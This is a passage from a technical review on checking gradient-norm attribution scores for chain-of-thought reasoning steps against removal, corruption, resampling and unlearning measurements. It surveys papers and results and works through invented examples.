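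A removal test exposes the error in ordinary saturation, but with redundancy its result agrees with the gradient, which can look like confirmation. This can easily happen in reasoning chains because models often restate their results. If the pens chain continued with "So Tom has 10 pens left.", deleting either that sentence or the one before it would still leave the number 10 in the chain.

A zero score is correct if the developer wants to know whether the answer would survive the loss of one particular sentence. To find out whether the answer depends on the result that both sentences state, the developer has to remove them together. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, compare this to a firing squad of two, where stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner because the other's shot is also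 fatal.

Edin and colleagues found the same structure inside attention. If an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions with the same content, blocking one moves its weight to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged. They proved that the gradient for the raw attention scores is nearly zero in such cases, and they found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. The steps at these positions keep the part of their gradient that runs through the values. To correct for this, they make the attention weights more even during the backward pass, which approximates the effect of blocking several positions at once.

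Low gradients are not a dependable sign of redundancy. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and compared each component's gradient norm with the accuracy lost when its output was replaced with an average. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting. In the sorting models, many components had large gradients but little effect on their own. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Part of that difference comes from removing more components. The gradients were taken with respect to weights, in toy models, so the result is only indirect evidence about reasoning steps.

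Removing groups of steps is the direct remedy, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A chain of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and even 20 steps have about a million subsets. A practical shortcut is to group the steps that state the same intermediate result and remove each group whole. Integrated gradients again split the credit equally, giving each step 5.

### The size of the error in trained models

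Researchers have measured the first-order error mainly for components such as attention heads, because they can overwrite a head's output and compare the result with the gradient's estimate. Zhang and Wang (2026) did this for 14 combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They used the projected gradient, ∇f · (h′ − h), so their errors come from the remainder R rather than from ignoring direction. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was between 0.35 and 0.72. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect but ranked 27th by its estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

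The main part of R is the curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = h′ − h and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, and suggest distrusting estimates whose score is above about 0.3. In a 410-million-parameter model, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

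In the earlier examples, such a score is 5 for the saturated step a, which is a clear warning. For the rippling step b, the estimate of 0.63 is entirely wrong, but the score is 0 because a sine has no curvature where it crosses zero.

Curvature at the chosen point explains much of the error in some cases and very little in others. Correcting for it in five small stages reduced the error from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on a task about choosing the right name. On factual questions, the same correction reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B only from 53% to 49%. A single large correction raised the error from 22% to 47% in one model whose changes were too big for the approximation.

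### Sensitivity as a limited causal measure

Despite these failures, a gradient gives causal information, not just a correlation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) starts from the usual definition of an individual causal effect, the change in the output when one internal value is raised by ε and the rest are held fixed. Dividing this change by ε and letting ε approach zero gives the partial derivative, which the paper calls a "limiting" causal effect.

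*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) argues against using gradients to estimate an average causal effect, because the values of the other inputs bias the estimate. This objection matters less when studying one particular reasoning chain.

Gradients are computed on the text the model actually wrote, so they avoid a problem with deletion, which can produce text unlike anything the model would write. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about images, where a classifier's score may drop after an edit because the edited image is unlike those it was trained on. If someone deletes the first sentence of the pens chain, the remaining text jumps from the question to "Giving away 2 leaves 10." The model's confidence might fall because of the jump rather than because the answer depended on the missing information.

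A gradient can also rank steps correctly while badly misestimating the size of their effects. Suppose each step adds an amount c_k to a total s, and the margin always rises with s. Gradient times input multiplies every c_k by the same slope, and removing a step with a larger c_k always lowers the margin more, so the two rankings agree however curved the function is. With m = 10 tanh(s) and contributions of 1 and 2, the estimates are 0.10 and 0.20, and the actual losses are 0.31 and 2.33. The order is correct, although the second estimate is too small by a factor of 12. The norm gives the same order only if the steps' vectors are also similar in length and alignment. When steps pass through separate nonlinear functions, as a and b did in the chain that combined tanh and the sine, neither measure is guaranteed to rank them correctly.

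Some measurements support this defence. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shifted each input of a transformer by one standard deviation and found that the effects correlated strongly with gradient-based scores, especially for data with linear relationships. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared projected gradients with measured effects for the connections inside a model. The gradients explained only 27% of the variance and overstated the effects by about a factor of two, but they were still better at picking out the connections behind a behaviour than automated circuit discovery, a slower search method.

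*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents gradients as a fast screen to run before interventions that take more compute. Testing only the steps with the highest norms would miss saturated and redundant steps, so some low-norm steps should be tested too, particularly those that state a result.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, divide their tests in a similar way when they score components. They measure a sample of components spread across high and low estimates, shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining tests on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26% less error than using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. The shift corrects the sizes of the unmeasured estimates but can't change their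 order, so a ranking of reasoning steps would benefit mainly from the exact measurements.

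## Checking a score by changing the steps

Researchers can test whether gradient-norm scores track what drives an answer by changing the reasoning steps, measuring how the answer responds, and checking whether the high-scoring steps had the largest effects. They have developed several ways to measure these effects. The methods differ in what replaces a step, what happens to the text after it, and which quantity they record, so a score can agree with the results of one method and disagree with those of another.

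The first test should be to shift a step's vectors by a tiny distance ε along the gradient and run the model again. The target should change by about ε times the gradient norm. If it doesn't, the code is wrong, ε is too large, or rounding error has hidden the change. Passing this test confirms that the score measures sensitivity, but doesn't show how changing the step itself would affect the answer.

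### Removing a step and keeping the rest

AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, deletes part of a text and leaves everything else as it was. It splits the question and the model's output into units, such as sentences, and removes them one at a time. After each removal, the model reads what is left, and the method records the average log-probability per token of every later unit. For each output unit t, it then fits a linear model:

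log-probability of unit t ≈ γ_t + Σ β_kt × (1 if unit k is present, 0 if not), summed over the earlier units k

The coefficient β_kt is the importance of unit k for unit t. If t is the answer, the coefficients give one score per step. Removing a unit shows its effect on all later units at once, so the n + 1 forward passes for n units give scores for every unit of the output, not only the answer.

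If every pass removes a single unit and the fit has no extra penalty, the linear model fits exactly, and β_kt is the drop in log-probability when unit k is removed. The linear model only matters once some passes remove two units at once. Suppose either of two steps is enough for the answer, and removing both lowers its log-probability by 1. Single removals give both steps a score of 0, but adding the pass that removes both raises each score to 0.5.

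Wei and colleagues tested a variant that adds as many randomly chosen pairs as there are units, which improved their results by about 1% at most. With 60 units, the variant covers 60 of the 1,770 possible pairs, so it would miss most pairs of steps that repeat each other.

A perturbation curve tests how well scores rank the earlier units that affect an output unit. For each output unit, the test removes the k highest-ranked earlier units together and plots the fall in the output unit's log-probability against k, up to 20% of the units. A larger area under the curve means a better ranking. Across four open reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT had a larger area than the sentence-masking method of Bogdan and colleagues in 19 of 20 combinations. Its lead was between 3% and 19% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On logic puzzles its lead was under 4%, and the sentence-masking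 method was slightly ahead on one model. AttriCoT's area on GSM8K was also 1.4 to 2.3 times that of the best ranking obtained by asking a language model which units mattered.

The comparison favours AttriCoT because the curve removes units and measures the same log-probability that AttriCoT was built to predict, while the masking method measures changes in whole token distributions. The result is good evidence that single removals predict the effect of removing several units, at least in these models. Wei and colleagues did not test a gradient score, but they did try a shortcut that needs only one full pass. They set a unit's attention weights to zero in one layer and estimated the effect on the output. The shortcut's area was only a third to a half of AttriCoT's, even for the best layer.

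Removing a step measures only the probability the model assigns to the same answer when that step is missing from its context. The main weakness of this method is that later text may still contain what the step said. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to deletion and masking in general in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, since other tokens can restore the lost information.

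### Corrupting a step

A milder change leaves the step in place and makes it wrong. For their True-Thinking Score, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, add small random offsets to the numbers in a step. They cut the chain right after the step, append "The final result is" and read off the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full chain. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with altered numbers in all the earlier steps:

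necessity = P(answer | intact context, original step) − P(answer | intact context, altered step)

sufficiency = P(answer | altered context, original step) − P(answer | altered context, altered step)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The second step of the pens chain, "Giving away 2 leaves 10.", can illustrate the score with invented probabilities. When the first step is correct, the model answers 10 with probability 0.95 if the second step is unchanged and 0.85 if it reads "leaves 11" instead. Necessity is the difference, 0.10, which is small because the model can redo the subtraction. When the first step wrongly gives 13 pens, the probabilities are 0.70 with the original second step and 0.10 with the altered one, so sufficiency is 0.60. The score is the average of necessity and sufficiency, 0.35. A test that used only the intact context would have rated the step as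 nearly irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues also found such gaps between necessity and sufficiency in real chains.

Most steps score close to zero. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. To check the scores, Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from a larger model's chains and had that model answer again. Accuracy dropped little when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps first.

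The method takes four forward passes per step. It cuts the text after the step, so a later restatement can't hide the step's effect. But it then measures what the model would answer if it had to stop there, which for an early step may have little to do with how the model reached its final answer. Number offsets also can't be applied to a step without numbers, such as "Let me try another approach." And because the score uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish a step that misleads the model from one that helps.

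Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also corrupt one step and drop everything after it, but they record a margin. Their measure is called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD):

margin = (logit of the correct answer − highest logit of any other token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

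An NLDD of 50 means that the corruption halved the margin. Ye and colleagues introduce S, the typical spread of a model's logits, to make models comparable, but S is the same constant in both margins and cancels in the second formula. The models are on one scale because the formula divides by the clean margin, which also inflates the score when that margin is small. If corruption moves the margin from 0.5 to −0.5, NLDD is 200, but the same fall from 10 to 9 gives 10.

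Their edits are more careful than random offsets. One changes "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and another changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". They reject an edit if it changes the length by more than two tokens or makes the text much less predictable to the model. They also paraphrase steps as a control, since rewording alone should have little effect.

On GSM8K, NLDD averaged about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles with made-up words, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma, although all three solved at least 99% of the puzzles. Corrupting the chain made Gemma more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the chain interferes with an answer Gemma has already computed. The edit itself might also explain the result, because inserting "No" could push a model towards answering "False"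 whatever the logic.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low NLDD is ambiguous, because the model may not have used the step or the earlier steps may already have been enough. Anyone who copies the design should also cut the clean chain where the altered chain is cut. Otherwise, the score includes the effect of losing the later steps.

### Letting the model write on

Unlike removal and corruption, resampling includes a step's influence on what the model writes next.

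Bogdan and colleagues compare the distribution of final answers in continuations that start just before a sentence with the distribution in those that start just after it. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. Continuations from before the sentence often begin by saying the same thing in other words, which would hide the sentence's effect. The comparison therefore includes only those "before" continuations whose first sentence differs enough in meaning from the original, which means that the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two sentences is below the median for the whole dataset.

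One of their cases shows what resampling captures. A model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its early reasoning leads towards 20, but the correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, it switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that end correctly rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer straight after sentence 13 misses this effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. A gradient computed on the finished text could easily miss it too, because the later sentences stay fixed. Over all 20 chains, resampling gave high importance to sentences that plan or backtrack, while forced answers favoured calculations.

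Du and colleagues point out two drawbacks of KL divergence. It doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards the answer or away from it, and it can be large because probability shifted between irrelevant answers. The filter for meaning also becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same sentence, because few different continuations remain.

Du and colleagues instead measure the advantage of a single step:

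advantage = P(reward | text up to and including the step) − P(reward | text before the step)

The reward is 1 if the continuation ends in the model's original answer or, in a second version, in the correct answer. The first version suits a gradient score computed on the model's own answer. In one chain, a sentence about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. A similarly worded sentence earlier in the chain did not change that probability.

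They estimate each probability from 50 continuations, so comparing two estimates reliably detects only differences of about 0.28 or more in the worst case. By the same formula, detecting a difference of about 0.20 takes 100 continuations at each point, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 392. To detect smaller changes, Du and colleagues pool neighbouring points in the chain. They look for places where the probability jumps and then stays at its new level, and call a step consequential if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1. In a small Qwen3 model, about 2% of steps met this standard, and about 0.5% did when the model used its longer thinking mode.

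Advantage can be close to zero for a step that the answer needs. Suppose a model writes a step 95% of the time and then reaches its answer with probability 0.9, but reaches it with probability only 0.1 after any other step. Before the step, the probability of reaching the answer is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the advantage is 0.9 − 0.86 = 0.04. Replacing the step with a different one would lower that probability by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1. Du and colleagues prove that the advantage always equals this drop multiplied by 1 − π, where π is the probability of writing the step, here 0.95. They did not measure the drop, because it's hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

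In an appendix, they dismiss saliency methods, including gradients, because these methods fail basic sanity checks and lack causal evidence. They cite earlier studies of saliency maps and attention weights, but don't compare any gradient score with their own measurements. The earlier studies are a good reason to test gradient scores on reasoning steps, but they don't show how well those scores would perform.

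### Altering the weights

Editing the text of a chain can hide a step's effect. If the model rewrites everything after the edit, it may compensate for the change, and if the later text is kept, that text may contain the missing information. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, avoid both problems by changing the model instead of the text. For each step, they briefly train a copy of the model to make that step unlikely given the text before it. A second training term keeps the copy's predictions on other chains close to the original model's.

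They then take the text before the step and the answer the original model gives when made to answer at that point. The step's credit is the absolute difference between the two models' average log-probability per token for that answer. Because the step never appears in the text, the credit measures whether the model's answer depends on the computation that would have produced the step, rather than on reading the step.

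Li and colleagues ran two checks that any reference should pass. They deleted the lowest-credit steps from 50 correct chains and found that accuracy stayed higher than when they chose steps by attention or by the model's uncertainty, particularly when they deleted many. They also tested the models that had unlearned a step on 25 unrelated problems. Accuracy was similar whether the unlearned step had high or low credit, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the difference in credit.

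The method needs a separate weight update for every step, and how its result should be interpreted depends on whether training suppressed only the intended step. Early in a chain, the answer the method uses may be a wrong guess that the model later abandons. A gradient score computed on the final answer would then be about a different answer.

### Why the references disagree

Consider "Three boxes of four make 12 pens.", followed by "Giving away 2 leaves 10." The same sentence can have a large effect or none:

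| Intervention | Text after the step | Likely effect on the answer 10 | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | Stays | Small, because the next sentence still contains 10 | One forward pass |
| Change 12 to 13 and ask for the answer | Cut | Large if the model uses the written number | Four passes for the True-Thinking Score, one for NLDD |
| Let the model continue from before the sentence | Rewritten | Near zero, because the model almost always works out 12 again | 50 to 100 continuations from each point |
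| Unlearn the sentence | None | Large if the answer depends on the computation behind the sentence | One weight update and two forward passes |

These results don't contradict each other. Deleting the sentence shows that it isn't necessary once the rest of the text is written, and resampling shows that the model was likely to write it.

Measurements on real chains also disagree. Besides resampling, Bogdan and colleagues tested a masking method that blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer, and records how much the predictions for each later sentence change. The resulting sentence-to-sentence effects had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise accounts for part of the disagreement. Masking also isolates direct effects, while resampling includes those that pass through intermediate sentences, and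 blocking attention puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

If two interventions on the same chains agree this weakly, saying that a score "finds the causal steps" has no definite meaning. A usable claim includes what replaced the step, what happened to the later text, and what changed in the output, such as "deleting the step and keeping the later text lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.2". For latent reasoning, which has no text to delete, it would include the vector that overwrote the latent state.

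### Comparing a score with a reference

The score and the reference should use the same target. If the score comes from the gradient of the answer's log-probability, the reference should be the change in the log-probability of the same tokens, and if it comes from the gradient of a margin, the reference should be the change in that margin. When the model is wrong, both should refer to the wrong answer it gave, or both to the correct one. A gradient norm has no sign, so it should be compared with the absolute size of the effects, while gradient times input can be compared with signed effects.

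Steps that state the final answer need separate treatment. They tend to score high, and removing them tends to affect the answer, so a single such step can produce a strong correlation between score and effect. Du and colleagues drop the step that gives the answer and everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues stop earlier, once more than 98% of continuations give the same answer.

Spearman's rank correlation is a reasonable summary because gradient norms and effects are on different scales. It should be computed within each chain and then averaged. Pooling the steps of all chains mixes in differences between chains, such as how confident the model was. With no ties, the formula for n steps is

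ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a step's two ranks. When only a few steps in a hundred have any real effect, however, ρ mostly reflects the order of steps that hardly matter. It then helps to report how many of the highest-scoring 5% of steps are also among the 5% with the largest effects.

Removal curves test the ranking more directly. One curve comes from deleting the highest-scoring steps first, a second from deleting the lowest-scoring first, and a third from deleting steps in random order. If the score is good, the first curve falls faster than the random one and the second falls more slowly. The random curve is essential because many chains still lead to the same answer after losing half their steps, whichever steps are removed. The horizontal axis should show tokens removed as well as steps removed. Otherwise, a score that favours long steps looks good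 simply because removing them deletes more text.

Ranking steps by length or by closeness to the answer gives two useful baselines that involve no gradient. Long steps tend to have larger Frobenius norms, and deleting them removes more information, so length alone could produce a positive correlation between the score and the effect of deletion. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps have larger effects on average. To be worth computing, a gradient score has to outperform both baselines on the same chains, or at least stay clearly correlated with the effect of deletion among steps of similar length and position.

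When several steps state the same result, the test should also remove them together to catch redundancy. Removing random groups of steps with about the same number of tokens shows how much of the effect comes from deleting more text. Nikankin and colleagues go further and remove whole subsequences of a chain.

An evaluation should report results for correct and incorrect answers separately, since averaging them can hide a failure. Du and colleagues trained models to pick out consequential steps from the text alone. On a measure where 1 is perfect, these models scored 0.28 to 0.30 for incorrect responses but only 0.065 to 0.10 for correct ones. One likely reason is that incorrect responses often go wrong in the step that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

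The spread across chains matters as much as the average. When Bogdan and colleagues compared masking with resampling, they reported a positive correlation in 19 of 20 chains and a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.27 for the mean. If the reference is based on sampling, one should also split the continuations into halves and compare them. When Du and colleagues did this, their measure reached only about 0.6 on the scale above, so it is fair to judge a predictor against 0.6 rather than 1.

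### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers and a chain of five steps, none of which states the answer. The reference value for each step is the drop in the answer's log-probability when we remove only that step.

| Step | Within-chain share | Rank | Drop in log-probability | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.0 | 5 | 4 |
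| 4 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. If the answer's probability starts at 0.90, removing step 1 lowers it to 0.81 and removing step 2 lowers it to 0.27. The step with the largest share therefore isn't the one whose removal lowers the probability the most. The score also ranks step 4 too low, so someone who kept only the two highest-scoring steps would have discarded it.

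The correlation of 0.3 is weak evidence in either direction. Of the 120 possible orders of five steps, 41 do at least this well, so a random ranking would score 0.3 or higher about a third of the time. The shares also fall steadily from step 1 to step 5, so a rule that ranks earlier steps higher would get the same 0.3 without a gradient.

The answer may have depended on step 1 even though the drop for that step was small. The model may have written step 2 because of step 1, which only resampling could reveal. Step 3 may also state the same result as step 1. Suppose it does, and removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.0. Treated as one unit, they rank first by both gradient and effect. Steps 2, 4 and 5 follow in the same order on both lists, so ρ rises from 0.3 to 1. With four units, a perfect match has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring at random, so the test would need repeating on other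 chains.

If 100 chains of five steps averaged 0.3, chance would be an implausible explanation, because the standard error of the mean would be about 0.05. But the result could be attributed to the gradient only if ranking the steps by position did clearly worse on the same chains.

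## What the checks found for written reasoning

No published study appears to have scored the steps of written chains by gradient norm and compared the scores with the effects of removing or resampling the same steps. Nikankin and colleagues came closest to testing gradient norms on written reasoning when they used them to guide a search for steps that a model can do without. Wang and colleagues used integrated gradients instead, and checked whether groups of selected segments raised the model's confidence more than the rest.

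### Which chains the search covered

Nikankin and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH-500 and HARP, a larger collection of mathematics problems with six difficulty levels. They tested GPT-OSS and the largest DeepSeek model on all six levels, and the other models on the first four.

Nikankin and colleagues kept a problem only if the model finished its chain within 8,000 tokens, answered correctly, and failed in at least four of five attempts when made to answer without reasoning. They then deleted "shortcut" steps, which either state the answer or lead the model to it in at least four of five attempts with no other step present. If the model could no longer reach the answer from the remaining steps, they dropped the chain.

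| MATH-500 problems left | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Chain finished | 479 | 370 | 437 | 453 | 408 |
| Chain needed for the answer | 397 | 295 | 314 | 339 | 324 |
| Answer correct | 330 | 262 | 279 | 291 | 299 |
| Solvable without shortcut steps | 235 | 114 | 130 | 121 | 156 |

Filtering left between 726 HARP problems for the smallest DeepSeek model and 2,430 for GPT-OSS. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the shortcut filter alone cut 3,014 chains to 1,022. The results therefore cover only correct chains from which the model can still work out the answer after every step that states it is removed. They provide no evidence about wrong answers, which developers often most want to explain.

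The search ran only on the sufficient prefix, the part of each chain up to the point where the model could already answer. This excluded the checking and restating that follow. On average, the prefix contained 64% of the steps for GPT-OSS on HARP and 34% for OLMo-3.

### What a shortened chain had to satisfy

The search looks for a small set of steps, called the core, that meets two conditions. One is a sufficiency of at least 0.8, meaning that at least four of five completions sampled after the shortened chain give the correct answer.

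The other is attainability, which measures whether the model might plausibly have written the shortened chain. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is e raised to the average loss per token and is low for text the model expects:

attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full chain)) / (PPL(direct answer) − PPL(full chain))

T is the shortened chain, and the direct answer is the correct answer placed immediately after the question. Suppose the full chain has a perplexity of 1.5 and the direct answer has a perplexity of 6.5. A shortened chain with a perplexity of 2.5 then has an attainability of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, which just meets the threshold. Without this condition, a chain that only stated the answer would pass.

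The attainability condition can also keep a step in the core because the text reads badly without it, even if the answer does not depend on it. For example, the search could not remove "Let's compute vectors." but could remove "Let's analyze.", although neither sentence contains a result. Fluency is probably not the main reason most steps stay, however, because thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 gave cores of similar size on MATH-500, and only 0.99 made them larger.

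Five completions are also a small sample. If removing a step lowers the model's true success rate to 60%, the shortened chain still passes the sufficiency test about a third of the time. The search retries failed removals as long as other removals succeed, so it probably accepts some harmful ones.

### Three ways to order the removals

Nikankin and colleagues compared three versions of the search. The gradient version uses the matrix of influences between steps to keep only the steps that feed the end of the prefix, directly or indirectly. It then removes the remaining steps one at a time, beginning with the step that has the lowest average influence on later steps, and restores a step if removing it makes either of the two conditions fail.

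In the second version, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the text, names the steps that don't contribute, and ranks the rest. The third version skips the initial selection and tries all steps in random order.

The gradient ranking never uses the loss on the answer, so the experiment tests a related score, not the basic gradient-norm score.

The average core, as a percentage of the steps in the prefix, was:

| Dataset | Order of removal | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo-3 7B |
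|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP | Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| HARP | Gradient | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| MATH-500 | Random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| MATH-500 | Gradient | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |

The gradient order left a smaller core than Gemini's order in all ten settings, by 9 to 16 percentage points. Random order also left a smaller core than Gemini's in all ten, by 5 to 12 points, so the comparison between the gradient order and random order matters more.

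The gradient version beat random order by 1.7 to 4.0 points in nine settings and lost by 2.2 points in one, OLMo-3 on HARP. That loss is uncertain because Nikankin and colleagues also report 20.1% for the same core in their step statistics, which would turn the loss into a 4-point lead. For GPT-OSS on HARP, where the prefix averages about 62 steps, the 3.2-point lead amounts to two steps.

Chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, though it could explain single entries. The 7-billion-parameter model had 130 usable problems on MATH-500, and its core sizes had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the standard error of the mean is 1.5 points, nearly as large as the lead of 1.7. On HARP, the standard errors are about 0.6 points or less, well below the leads of 2 to 4 points. Gradient norms seem to carry some information about which steps a model can do without.

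### What a small lead can and can't establish

The size of the lead is a poor measure of how well the scores track causal effects, because every version of the search tests its removals. A bad ranking causes more failed attempts, but the search still ends with a core that meets both conditions.

The order of removal matters only when a chain contains more than one route to the answer. Suppose a chain derives a total twice, once in a single step and once in a pair of steps that only work together. If the search removes the single step first, it has to keep the pair, and the core has two steps. If it removes one of the pair first, it can remove the other too, and the core has one step. A random order leaves 1.33 steps on average, and the best order leaves 1. In a chain with only one route, every order ends with the same core, apart from sampling noise, so a perfect ranking would gain nothing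 over a random one.

A 3-point lead could therefore come from scores that track effects closely in chains with few alternative routes, or from scores that track effects loosely in chains with many alternative routes.

Some of the lead may also come from the initial selection, which only the random version lacks. This stage drops many steps at once, which can succeed where removing them one at a time fails. If a chain contains "Wait, is that right?" followed by "Yes, it is.", deleting only the question leaves an answer without its question and raises the perplexity, while deleting both leaves normal text. A selection stage doesn't guarantee success, since Gemini's version also had one and did worse than random order. A clean comparison would give the random version a selection stage that drops the same number of steps at random. The gradient version dropped 24 to 38% of the prefix at this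 stage, and 69 to 82% of the steps eventually proved removable, so dropping a random third might often have passed as well.

Gradient norms can save time in shortening chains even if they don't track what drives the answer, because the search verifies the result. For GPT-OSS on HARP, selecting steps by gradient norm removed about 23 steps per chain after checking at most ten thresholds, whereas removing 23 steps one at a time takes at least 23 checks, each with five completions. Nikankin and colleagues note that the random version took much longer to run.

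On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues go further and treat the smaller cores as evidence that the gradient procedure "correctly identifies more steps as removable". This is true of the removed steps as a group, since the model can still answer without them. But each label need not describe a fixed property of a step. In the example with two routes, the single step is essential to one core and absent from the other.

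### Other gradient scores in the same search

Nikankin and colleagues repeated the search on MATH-500 with gradient times input and with integrated gradients. For integrated gradients, they used five points along the path and the average of the chain's tokens as the baseline. Both methods and the plain gradient norm gave similar cores, smaller than those from random order or from Gemini. Integrated gradients did slightly better than the plain norm overall but took far more computation. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the cores were 27.8% with the plain norm, 29.2% with gradient times input and 26.1% with integrated gradients.

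Gradient times input gave a smaller core than the norm for GPT-OSS (26.9% against 30.8%) and the 7-billion-parameter model (21.0% against 23.1%), but a larger one for OLMo-3 (19.7% against 18.0%). The difference for GPT-OSS is bigger than the norm's improvement over random order. The choice of gradient score may hardly matter, or the search may be unable to separate good scores from mediocre ones because its checks correct many of a ranking's mistakes.

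### Changing one step at a time

Nikankin and colleagues changed single steps in four ways, leaving the rest of the chain intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler of the same length, had another model paraphrase it, or overwrote its activations with an average from ten other chains in which they had placed the same step. In the vast majority of cases, sufficiency barely changed, so they removed whole groups of steps instead. They attribute the small effect of single-step changes to redundancy, because the model can recover the answer from other steps.

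The measure is also coarse. If an intervention lowers the model's true success rate from 100% to 90%, all five completions will still be correct 59% of the time. Measuring the change in the answer's log-probability could reveal effects that five right-or-wrong completions miss.

The interventions did differ in how far they moved the activations of later steps. Deletion and filler generally caused larger shifts than paraphrasing or averaging, and steps that produced a large shift under one intervention tended to do so under the others. All four interventions keep the later text fixed, however, so this agreement doesn't extend to resampling.

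In a chain where no single deletion changes the answer, a step's top gradient-norm score can't show that the step was necessary for the answer. At most, the score identifies a step that belongs to a group the answer depends on.

### Gradients and ablation in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, an earlier version of *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a direct correlation between gradient norms and measured effects for the components of small transformers that reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model had four layers and 20 components (16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks). The training lists had three to seven numbers. For the comparison, Ye used longer lists, choosing for each model a length at which it solved between 20% and 75% of the cases.

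Ye scored each component by the Frobenius norm of its gradient, averaged over 50 batches of lists. An attention head's gradient was with respect to the weights that produce the values, and a feed-forward block's was with respect to its second-layer weights. Ye compared these scores with the accuracy lost after replacing the component's output with an average.

The rank correlation averaged 0.73 for reversing (range 0.47 to 0.88) and 0.32 for sorting (range −0.11 to 0.73) across ten models per task, each trained from a different random start. With only 20 components, a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from chance. All ten reversing models exceed that level, but only two of the sorting models do. The wide spread for sorting may be mostly chance, since correlations between unrelated rankings of 20 items would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, close to the 0.24 observed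 for the sorting models.

Ye also counted components whose two ranks differed by at least six places. These were either "hidden heroes," with a low gradient and a large effect, or "gradient bloats," with a high gradient and a small effect. They made up 12% of the components in the reversing models and about 35% in the sorting models. If the rankings were unrelated, the figure would be about 52%, so the gradient was still informative for sorting, though much less than for reversing.

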